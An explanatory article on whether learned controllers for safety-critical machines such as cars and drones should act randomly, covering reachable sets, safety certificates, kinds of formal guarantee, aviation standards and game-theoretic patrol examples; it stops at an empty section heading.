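# Randomness in Safety-Critical Controllers: Its Uses and Its Cost to Formal Guarantees

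## Random controllers and the kinds of guarantee they can be given

A controller is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it senses. In adaptive cruise control, for example, the controller sets the throttle or brake several times a second based on the gap to the car ahead. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, but increasingly they train neural networks instead, often by reinforcement learning. In this method, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a training algorithm makes the ones that earn reward more likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call a controller a "policy".

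A deterministic controller always takes the same action in the same state. A random controller draws its action, or the network weights that produce the action, from a probability distribution, so a car using one may brake one time and coast the next in the same state. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good idea in a machine that can hurt people, and much of the disagreement is about what an engineer can prove about the machine before it runs.

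### The closed loop

The controller and the thing it controls, which engineers call the plant, form a loop. The plant is in some state $x_t$, the controller picks an action $u_t$, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write one turn of the loop as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

where $f$ stands for the physics of the plant and $w_t$ for noise in it, such as gusts of wind.

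Car-following is a convenient example because its state can be very small. In the version used in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), the car ahead holds a constant speed and two numbers describe the state: the gap $p$ and the speed $v$ at which the gap is closing. A collision means $p < 0$, but in many states a crash is already unavoidable before then. If the brakes can reduce the car's speed by at most $b$ metres per second every second, the car needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop closing in. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second and $b = 8$, it needs 25 metres, so with 24 metres left it will crash whatever the controller does, because of a mistake made some steps earlier.

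This is why checking the network alone is not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy that holds up at every step can still end in a violation as errors build up over a long run. Benchmarks also often require more than avoiding a crash. In the one in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), the car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind the car ahead. For fifty steps of a tenth of a second, it must keep a gap in metres of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its speed in metres per second, which is 52 metres at the start.

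### Where the randomness comes from

The most familiar source is the action itself. With a short list of actions, the network gives each action $a$ a score $z_a$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{a'}}}$$

Scores of 5 for braking, 1 for coasting and −1 for accelerating give probabilities of about 98, 1.8 and 0.24 per cent. For a continuous action such as brake pressure, the usual choice is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The network outputs the mean, and the controller adds a random amount to it.

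A controller's weights can also be random. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and training adjusts the distributions to fit the data. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, define a controller that draws a full set of weights from these distributions, runs the resulting ordinary network, and takes its action. A controller may draw new weights at every step, as theirs does, or once per run, as in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017). Any run with weights drawn once could also occur with weights redrawn at every step, but the reverse is not true, so anyone who offers a guarantee has to state which case it covers.

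A controller with uncertain weights can still behave deterministically. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained Bayesian networks to steer a simulated car. The car always took the most likely steering angle, so the same camera image gave the same action. The spread of the weights served only to measure confidence. By contrast, a Bayesian neural network controller in the strict sense samples its weights when it acts.

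Engineers also add some noise only to make the controller try new things in training. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the two standard methods, which are to add fresh Gaussian noise to the action at each step, or to add noise to the weights at the start of an episode (one training run from beginning to end) and keep it fixed throughout. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that fresh noise lets the controller try many strategies within one episode, while fixed noise shows where a single strategy leads in the long run. Engineers can remove either kind of noise after training, which leaves a deterministic controller. A proof about the finished car can then ignore the noise, but a proof about the training period must account for it.

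Noise in the plant differs from randomness in the controller because the designer does not choose it. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models this noise as a disturbance that can take any value within fixed bounds, with no probabilities attached. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) instead models the plant as a learned Bayesian neural network with added Gaussian noise, run by a deterministic controller. It then proves a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. When the modelled noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, a bound on the probability is generally the strongest guarantee available, even if the controller is deterministic.

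### Support, reachable sets and certificates

The support of a random draw is the set of all values it can take, however unlikely. A softmax controller's support includes every action on its list. A Gaussian controller's support includes every real number, unless the hardware clips the output.

The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed start and under any allowed draw. If $X_t$ is the reachable set at step $t$ and $W$ is the set of possible plant noise, then

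$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(x,u,w) : x \in X_t,\ u \in \mathrm{supp}\,\pi(x),\ w \in W \,\}$$

This formula contains no probabilities, so the 0.24 per cent chance of accelerating counts as much as the 98 per cent chance of braking. The case for deterministic controllers starts from this equal weighting.

Verification programs rarely compute the reachable set exactly, and for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can. Instead, they compute a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it, typically a collection of boxes. The controller is certified safe if the boxes contain no unsafe states; otherwise the analysis is inconclusive. Kresse and colleagues simulated a car that did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but reachability analysis could not certify it because the boxes met the unsafe region after three steps. They could not tell whether the sampling had missed a rare failure or the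 boxes were too loose.

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it enters. Reachability analysis finds one when the set of states reachable at the next step fits inside the set for the current step. The computation can then stop, and if none of the sets computed so far contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. Kresse and colleagues found an invariant set within 200 steps for each of their five car-following controllers, after repairing them.

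A certificate is a mathematical object whose checked properties prove a claim about the running system. Often it is a function $h$ of the state, with the safe set defined as all states where $h \ge 0$. The attraction, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, is that a condition on individual states replaces a condition on every possible run. For the car a natural candidate is the gap minus the braking distance:

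$$h(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

When the car brakes at rate $a$, $h$ changes at the rate $v(a/b - 1)$. At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, full braking ($a = b$) keeps $h$ at zero, and gentler braking makes it negative. So the set is invariant under a controller that always brakes fully at the edge.

Wang and colleagues call a set control-invariant if some action can always keep the system inside it, and forward-invariant if the controller in use always does. If the controller brakes fully at the edge only 98 times out of 100, the system will eventually leave the set, even though the set is still control-invariant. For controllers with random weights, Lechner and colleagues therefore require a set that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave under any weights the controller may draw.

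### Sure, probabilistic and expected-cost guarantees

Write $U$ for the unsafe states. A sure guarantee is a proof that no possible run reaches one:

$$X_t \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t$$

An "almost sure" guarantee requires safety with probability 1. This is the same as requiring every possible run to be safe, except that it allows unsafe runs if their total probability is zero.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within some number of steps $T$ stays below a stated number $\delta$:

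$$\Pr(x_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta$$

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) requires the guarantee to hold from every allowed starting state, not just on average over them. The same probability is also a weaker guarantee when it applies to each step rather than to a whole run. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each step, and a 99 per cent chance of safety at each of fifty steps gives only about a 61 per cent chance for the run if the steps are independent. Lechner and colleagues argue that a 99.9 per cent guarantee for one self-driving car is not good enough if millions of them are on the road.

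Some probabilistic guarantees are based on simulation, which introduces a second probability that is easy to confuse with $\delta$. By the formula in Michelmore and colleagues, about 26,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate the chance of safety to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. That confidence level describes how reliable the estimate is, not how safe the car is.

Expected-cost guarantees come out of the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the history before them. The task is to find the policy with the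 highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ for each step, such as one unit for every moment spent too close to the car ahead, and a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d$$

An expected-cost guarantee keeps harm, averaged over runs, within the budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form largely to its convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can weight the cost and optimise a single sum of the two. But any particular run can still exceed the budget, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly of its own safety definition.

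*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how wide the gap can be between an expected-cost guarantee and a sure one. The controller chooses repeatedly between left and right. Left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and right ends the run. Suppose that expected damage must not exceed 5, with no discounting. The optimal policy for that constraint goes left with probability 5/6 each time and meets the constraint, with average damage of exactly 5. Yet the chance that a run does more than 5 units of damage is $(5/6)^6$, or about a third, and about one run in 38 does 20 or more. Because the damage has no upper limit, the policy fails a sure guarantee of "never more than 5", or of never more than any other number. A controller that keeps count, goes left five times and then goes right never exceeds 5, and it earns the same average reward.

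An expected-cost guarantee can also limit the probability of failure if each unsafe step has a cost of one. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is at most $\delta$, the probability is too. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this type to derive a probabilistic guarantee from an expected-cost one. However, limiting the probability to $\delta$ does not limit the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$. For example, a car that gets too close in one run out of 100, and then stays too close for ten steps, has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.1.

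The guarantee a system needs depends on the consequences of a single failure. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. It accepts soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover, for example after slightly exceeding a speed limit. Lechner and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that constrained Markov decision processes are unsuitable where a single violation is catastrophic.

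### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether randomness in a controller is worth having when one of these proofs is needed. Some hold that any controller that needs a guarantee should be deterministic, because each extra value it could draw is another case for the proof to cover. Others argue that certain safety problems call for random actions, for instance when an opponent can learn and exploit a fixed rule, or when the controller cannot tell two different situations apart. A compromise is to let the controller draw at random only within a verified safe set, with a shield (a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions) to keep it there. A few results show that deliberate randomness can even make a guarantee possible for a network that would otherwise be too erratic to prove anything about.

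## The case for deterministic controllers wherever a guarantee is required

Engineers who train a controller with random actions commonly remove the randomness before they deploy it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that random controllers typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability that driving, industrial plants and robotics require. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rejected a random policy for a four-rotor drone because it could fly badly and unpredictably. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

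The more serious argument against randomness in a controller is that it makes safety harder to prove. Unpredictability alone is a weak objection, since few people would mind a car whose braking varies randomly by one per cent from one moment to the next. But a sure guarantee must cover every action the controller could draw, and the usual kinds of noise include dangerous ones. In a wide class of problems, removing the noise need not make the controller less safe, because some deterministic controller is as safe as any random one. A small probability of failure is also a poor substitute for a sure guarantee once millions of copies are running. Finally, a controller that repeats itself is easier to test, and engineers can more easily reconstruct what it did after an accident. Each of these claims is right under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement is about how often those conditions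 hold.

### Noise without limits

A Bayesian neural network with Gaussian weights typically produces outputs with unbounded support, so a dangerous action has a small but non-zero probability. Lechner and colleagues conclude that such controllers are usually unsafe by default. Adding Gaussian noise directly to the action also gives dangerous actions a non-zero probability.

A system with a single number for its state is enough to show this. Let $x$ be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative to the left and positive to the right, and call the car unsafe when $|x|$ exceeds 1. At each step the controller shifts the car sideways by $u$, which removes half of the error and adds some noise $w$:

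$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5\,x_t + w_t$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$. Without noise, the error halves at every step, so a car that starts within a metre of the centre always stays within a metre of it. This proves that the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant set.

Now let the noise take any value up to $h$ in either direction. If the error is at most $r_t$ at one step, it is at most $r_{t+1} = 0.5\,r_t + h$ at the next, and repeating this brings the bound towards $2h$. The car is therefore certain to stay in the safe region if it starts there and $h$ is at most 0.5. Even from the edge of the region, halving the error brings it to 0.5, and the worst draw takes it back to no more than 1. With any larger $h$, a long enough run of bad draws pushes the car out.

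Gaussian noise has no such limit. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.2. The variance $s^2$ of the error settles where $s^2 = 0.25\,s^2 + 0.04$, which gives a long-run standard deviation of 0.231. The edge of the safe region is then 4.33 standard deviations from the centre, and about 15 steps in a million are unsafe, or roughly one every two hours at ten steps a second. From the centre of the lane, the chance of leaving the safe region in a single step is below one in a million, but the reachable set after that step is the entire number line, so no sure guarantee is possible even for one step.

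Physical limits on the actuator do not restore the guarantee. If the steering clips extreme commands, the support shrinks to the steering's full range, and a sure guarantee then requires every command in that range to be safe in every reachable state. A plant that met this requirement would be safe under any controller. Computers cannot draw unbounded numbers, but this does not help much either. The Box–Muller method, a common way of generating Gaussian noise, never returns a value more than about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean when its inputs have 32 bits of precision. In the lane example, this still lets $w$ reach 1.33, far beyond the 0.5 that the proof allows.

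A deliberate cut-off works much better. Suppose the controller redraws $w$ whenever it exceeds 0.4 in either direction. The reachable interval then tends to 0.8, which restores the sure guarantee. The controller discards fewer than one draw in 20, and the standard deviation of the noise falls only from 0.2 to about 0.18. A cut-off at 0.5 would also work and would discard about one draw in 80. So the argument from support is only an argument against unbounded noise. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) takes this approach for controllers in training, using a constrained planner to keep the random actions inside a safe set, though the restriction complicates the gradients that training needs. Lechner and colleagues do something similar with weights.

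Bounded noise still uses up safety margin. If the noise is cut off at $h$ and the wind can push the car sideways by up to $d$ at each step, the car is certain to stay in its lane only when $h + d \le 0.5$. A deterministic controller can therefore tolerate wind pushes of up to 0.5, while a random one with a cut-off at 0.4 can tolerate only 0.1.

Engineers can also miss the effect of the support if they certify one controller and deploy another. Marzari and colleagues define the policy to be verified as a fixed function from inputs to outputs. In their example of a typical check, a robot faces an obstacle, and "forward" must never be the highest-scoring action, whatever the sensor noise. That check is sufficient if the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. A robot that instead samples from a softmax over the scores can pass the check and still occasionally drive forward.

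### When the plant is noisy too

The best reply to the case for deterministic controllers also comes from the lane equation. If the controller is deterministic and $w$ comes from crosswinds, the mathematics stays the same, so about 15 steps in a million are still unsafe and the sure guarantee is still impossible.

This is normal in control theory that models disturbances as Gaussian. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system under unbounded noise leaves any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because a large enough disturbance eventually arrives. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) likewise notes that a constant risk at every step rules out a guarantee for unlimited time. Both papers instead bound the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps.

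Cosner and colleagues obtain theirs from a certificate function $h(x)$ like the one for the braking car, but with a maximum value $M$. Suppose that from every state $x$ the expected value of $h$ at the next step is at least $\alpha h(x) + \delta$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ between 0 and $M(1-\alpha)$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\left(\alpha + \frac{\delta}{M}\right)^K$$

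For the lane example, the natural choice $h = 1 - x^2$ meets the condition with $M = 1$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.71$. This bounds the exit probability of a car that starts in the centre by $1 - 0.96^K$, or 87 per cent for 50 steps. The true probability is about 0.07 per cent. Using $1 - x^4$ instead lowers the bound to 25 per cent, which is still hundreds of times too high. An engineer who gives up the sure guarantee may therefore get only a very loose bound, at least until someone finds a better $h$.

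One answer from defenders of deterministic controllers is that real winds have a maximum strength, and Gaussian noise is only a convenient model of them. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) rules out guaranteeing safety with certainty under unbounded noise in general, but allows for it in special cases, such as noise whose effect stays within a compact (closed and bounded) set. A guarantee that relies on a maximum wind strength holds only if the wind never exceeds the assumed value, so someone has to justify that value.

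Even if the maximum disturbance is unknown, adding deliberate noise to an already noisy plant usually makes the probabilistic guarantee worse, and the effect can be large. In the lane example with crosswinds of standard deviation 0.2, adding independent controller noise of the same size doubles the variance. The long-run standard deviation rises from 0.231 to 0.327, and unsafe steps rise from 15 to about 2,200 per million. Failures become about 150 times more frequent because they lie in the far tail of the distribution, where even a moderate increase in spread has a large effect.

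Because of plant noise, then, a deterministic controller does not always make a sure guarantee possible. But this gives little support to the claim that controller noise is harmless because the plant is already noisy.

### Why a fixed rule can be as safe as any random one

In one important class of problems, random actions cannot make a system safer than the best fixed rule does, so they offer no safety gain that might justify giving up a sure guarantee.

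Suppose that an engineer wants the controller with the best chance of staying safe for $T$ steps. Write $V_k(x)$ for the best achievable chance of staying safe from step $k$ to the end, starting in state $x$. At the last step, $V_T(x)$ is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not. At earlier steps, unsafe states still have value 0, and for safe states

$$V_k(x) = \max_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x,\ u_k = u\,\big]$$

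The engineer computes the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each state, working backwards from the final step. In any state, a random controller's probability of staying safe is a weighted average of the probabilities for its possible actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Applying this at each step, from last to first, shows that a controller that always takes the action with the highest probability of staying safe is at least as safe as every random one.

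The argument requires that the controller observe the full state and that whoever computes the rule know the transition probabilities. The aim must be to maximize the probability of a single event, such as staying safe throughout, and there must be no opponent choosing its own moves. The controller may also need a clock, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain. The maximum must exist, as it always does when the list of actions is finite, which is the case students usually meet in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*.

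In *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes*, Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2014) supply the condition missing for continuous actions. They study the chance of reaching a target by a deadline without leaving a safe set, using a backward recursion from Summers and Lygeros. They prove that some deterministic rule attains the maximum at every step if the set of actions is compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The range of brake pressures from zero to full is compact. The paper defines policies as deterministic, so the comparison with random controllers still needs the averaging step above.

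Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, prove a broader result by a different method, in which the controller makes all its coin tosses before the run begins. Imagine an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. With two actions available, the controller takes the first action at step $n$ if the $n$th number is no greater than the probability it currently gives that action. Once the list is fixed, nothing in the controller is random any more. If $\sigma$ is the original random controller, $\sigma_z$ the deterministic one that uses list $z$, $\nu$ the distribution of the lists and $\varphi$ the objective, then

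$$\Pr{}^{\sigma}(\varphi) = \int \Pr{}^{\sigma_z}(\varphi)\, d\nu(z)$$

The random controller's chance of success is the average over all lists of random draws, so at least one list must do at least as well as the average. For example, a controller that tosses a coin to choose between a plan that is 98.8 per cent safe and one that is 99.2 per cent safe is 99 per cent safe overall, so it would be safer to always follow the second plan.

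This proof still works if the controller sees only part of the state, provided that the deterministic replacement can base its actions on everything it has observed so far. The proof does not cover controllers without such a memory. The result also applies to only one starting state at a time, so the best list for one start may be a poor one for another.

When there are opponents, however, the list that does well may differ from one opponent to the next, and an opponent who can anticipate the chosen list can exploit it. Chatterjee and colleagues report that random strategies are stronger when both players move at once, or when one sees less than the other. Enough safety problems are of these kinds to support a separate case for random actions.

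The theorem can also fail when there is a second objective. In a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost budget, the best controller may have to be random. Random controllers are also easier to compute in this setting. McMahan notes that algorithms can efficiently find the best random controller for an expected-cost budget, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems widely thought to have none. For problems with finitely many states and actions, McMahan's own algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic controller in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. It works for budgets that must hold on average and for budgets that no run may exceed, but not for limits on the probability of going over budget, where even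 a good approximation is provably hard to compute.

Even when a good deterministic controller exists, engineers may not be able to train it. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* raises concerns about random policies in flight but acknowledges that training methods based on them tended to solve a broader range of problems, perhaps because they have fewer poor solutions to get stuck in. This is why so many engineers train with noise and then remove it. Montenegro and colleagues explain that with less noise, training more closely optimises the controller that will actually run, but with too little, learning slows down or settles on a bad solution. They prove that training with noise can still converge to the best deterministic controller, but only under an assumption called weak gradient domination, which roughly means that learning can stall only near the best solution.

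Removing the noise, however, produces a different controller, with a different reward and cost. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines this on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a hopper, using controllers trained at five noise levels, with variances from 0.01 to 1, and then run without noise. The noise level used in training affects how well the noise-free controller performs and whether it stays under the cost limit. Any guarantee that held for the noisy controller, including that it stays under the cost limit, therefore needs checking again after the noise is removed.

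### Small failure rates in a large fleet

Lechner and colleagues' remark about a 99.9 per cent guarantee and millions of vehicles is an illustration without data from a real fleet, and how persuasive it is depends on what the 99.9 per cent refers to. If it is the chance of completing one trip safely, a million cars making two trips a day would have about 2,000 failures daily. To keep the expected number below one a year, the failure probability per trip would have to be under about 1.4 in a billion. Demonstrating that rate by simulation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take more than two billion runs without a failure.

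The obvious objection is that safety standards accept some rate of failure, and a random controller can meet such a target. Certification practice for large aeroplanes, for example, tolerates a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. In the lane example, at ten steps a second, lowering the standard deviation of the noise from 0.2 to 0.11 reduces unsafe steps from one in two hours to fewer than one in a billion hours. The designer also chose the distribution of this noise and so knows it exactly, unlike that of the wind.

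So the fleet argument is an objection to failure rates that are too high for the number of machines in service, not to randomness as such. It also applies to deterministic controllers, because their sure guarantees hold only if the model of the plant is right and the brakes work. Aviation's numerical targets deal mainly with equipment that breaks, while software standards prescribe how carefully engineers must develop and test a program. A random controller that will occasionally choose a dangerous action by design still fits neither approach well, and its maker would have to explain why the risk is there at all when a cut-off would remove it.

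A fleet of identical deterministic controllers repeats its mistakes. If glare at a junction makes the controller steer wrongly, every car that meets the same glare in the same state will steer wrongly too. A random controller might fail there only some of the time. But a mistake that always recurs is easier to find and correct.

### Tests, accident inquiries and certification

The softmax controller in the car-following example accelerates towards the car ahead with a probability of 0.24 per cent when it should brake. An engineer who tests that exact situation 100 times has about a 78 per cent chance of never seeing the error. A deterministic controller either makes the error in the first test or never makes it in that state. After a crash, investigators can also reproduce a deterministic controller's decisions by feeding it the recorded sensor data.

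Good record-keeping removes much of this advantage. Computers generate "random" numbers by running a deterministic algorithm from a starting number called a seed. If the car records its seed, or each draw, investigators can replay a random controller just as exactly. Even a fixed rule may not behave identically on real hardware, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Logs do not remove the deterministic controller's advantage in testing before deployment, where it needs only one run per situation and a random controller needs many.

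Regulators have so far approached the question indirectly. Existing aviation software standards assume that engineers can specify a system's behaviour in advance, trace it to written requirements and check it with deterministic tests. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. This wording is loose, since a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in the sense that matters here. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is more precise in a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, which says that when a system learns from data, engineers may be unable to describe its behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems.

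The restrictions in the new guidance mostly concern how engineers train a network and whether it changes in service. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE's numbering), with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. According to The Air Current, its first version will cover only "frozen" models, whose weights no longer change, trained by supervised learning, on examples with known correct answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's own proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it intends at first to limit how critical AI's functions may be and to prevent continuous learning in safety-related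 systems. Reinforcement learning does appear in the EASA Concept Paper, a separate guidance document. The agency put the paper's proposed third issue out for a ten-week consultation.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside the first version of ED-324, whether or not it chooses its actions at random. The requirement that a model be frozen does not by itself exclude a Bayesian neural network trained on recorded flights, because its maker can freeze the distribution of the weights. The controller will still act differently from one draw of the weights to the next.

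## The case that some safety problems call for random actions

If a random controller can guarantee safety with certainty, so can a deterministic one that always takes, in each state, one fixed action the random controller might have drawn there. Every run of the deterministic controller is also a possible run of the random one, so if the random controller has no unsafe runs, neither does the deterministic one. This holds even if there is an opponent, the sensors are poor or the model is uncertain. The safety case for random actions therefore has to rest on averages or probabilities, or on tasks in which the machine must also get something done.

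On those terms, the case for random actions is sometimes strong. The theorem that a fixed rule can be as safe as any random one assumes a single objective, known probabilities, no opponent, and a controller that can see or remember enough. If any one of these assumptions fails, there are problems in which a random controller beats every deterministic one. Most of these problems have a deterministic workaround, but the workaround usually has drawbacks.

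### A budget for expected cost

Suppose a controller chooses once between going fast, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and going slowly, which has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3. A deterministic controller must go slowly, because going fast would exceed this limit, so its reward is 0. A random controller that goes fast with probability $q$ has an expected reward and an expected cost of $q$, so it can set $q$ to 0.3 and get an expected reward of 0.3.

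However, 30 per cent of the random controller's runs have a cost of 1, more than three times the budget, and only those runs earn any reward. If the cost represents a collision, the limit should apply to every run, and the best controller then always goes slowly.

The advantage also shrinks when the choice comes up repeatedly, because a deterministic controller can keep count, as in the earlier example of going left or right. Over ten trips with a total budget of 3, it can go fast three times and match the random controller's average reward without ever exceeding the budget. If the budget is not a whole number, the deterministic controller's total reward falls short by less than one unit, however many trips there are. Even in larger problems, if there are finitely many states and a single budget, the best random controller has to choose at random in at most one state.

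Chance events in the plant can also replace the coin flip. Suppose the road is dry 30 per cent of the time and the car can detect this before choosing its speed. A controller that goes fast only on dry roads is deterministic, and it earns 0.3 at an expected cost of 0.3.

McMahan's algorithm for deterministic controllers can find rules like this. It turns the problem around and looks for the cheapest way to earn a required amount of reward, which McMahan calls a value demand. The controller keeps track of its current demand $v$. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it sets a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each state $s'$ that might come next, such that

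$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{s'} \ge v$$

In the example, an initial demand of 0.3 becomes a demand of 1 if the road is dry and 0 if it is wet. The demands make it possible to work backwards from the final step. Without them, how much of its budget the controller can use on a dry road depends on how much it would have used on a wet one, so it cannot make either choice separately. Finding the best demands is still as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by rounding the demands.

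For a problem with $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best deterministic controller in a time proportional to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\epsilon^3}$$

The algorithm returns a controller that always respects the budget, or reports that no deterministic controller can. It runs in polynomial time, but that can still be impractical. With 50 steps, 1,000 states and 3 actions, the running-time formula gives more than $10^{27}$ operations, even if $\epsilon$ is as large as the biggest reward. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is mainly of theoretical interest for problems of this size.

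It also requires known transition probabilities, a single constraint, and rewards that are either moderate in size or, for a guarantee in percentage terms, non-negative. McMahan reports that with two constraints, even finding a deterministic controller that satisfies both is NP-hard. An engineer with separate average budgets for near misses and battery use may therefore have to accept a random controller because it is the only kind they can compute. No algorithm can help in the one-off choice between fast and slow, where even the best deterministic controller gets no reward.

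### Opponents who cannot see the draw

A robot guards a building with two gates, A and B, and can watch only one each night. An intruder tries one gate. The robot always stops an intruder at the gate it is watching. Gate A also has a lock that stops the intruder half the time when the robot is at gate B. The chances of stopping the intruder are as follows.

| | Intruder tries A | Intruder tries B |
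|---|---|---|
| Robot watches A | 1 | 0 |
| Robot watches B | 0.5 | 1 |

The intruder has studied the robot for weeks and knows its rule. If the robot always watches A, the intruder goes to B and always gets in. If it always watches B, the intruder goes to A and gets in half the time. If the robot instead watches A with probability $p$, it stops an intruder at A with probability $0.5 + 0.5p$ and an intruder at B with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities are equal when $p$ is one third, and the robot then stops two intruders in three whichever gate they choose, compared with at most one in two under any deterministic rule.

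Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who always picks rock loses to anyone who notices. Security services use this reasoning too. Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, cite a programme at Los Angeles International Airport that draws on game theory.

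The advantage disappears if the intruder can see where the robot is before choosing a gate. The intruder then goes to B when the robot is at A, and to A when it is at B. The random patrol stops only $\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac23 \times 0.5$, or one intruder in three, which is worse than always watching B. Changing the probabilities does not help. If $M(u,v)$ is the chance of stopping an intruder at gate $v$ when the robot is at gate $u$, then for any probabilities $p(u)$

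$$\sum_u p(u)\, \min_v M(u,v) \;\le\; \max_u \min_v M(u,v)$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The right-hand side is what the best deterministic rule achieves.

How much a random controller gains therefore depends on how long its draws stay secret. A patrol robot may be able to hide its choice all night, but a drone dodging a pursuer reveals its choice as soon as it banks, so the surprise lasts only as long as the pursuer's reaction time. The random number generator's seed must also stay secret during the run, because anyone who obtains it, for example from a log kept for accident investigators, can predict every draw.

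A secret schedule would work as well as fresh coin tosses. The security company could toss the coins for a year's patrols in advance and load the results into the robot, as long as it keeps them secret and never reuses them.

### False observations and repeated attempts

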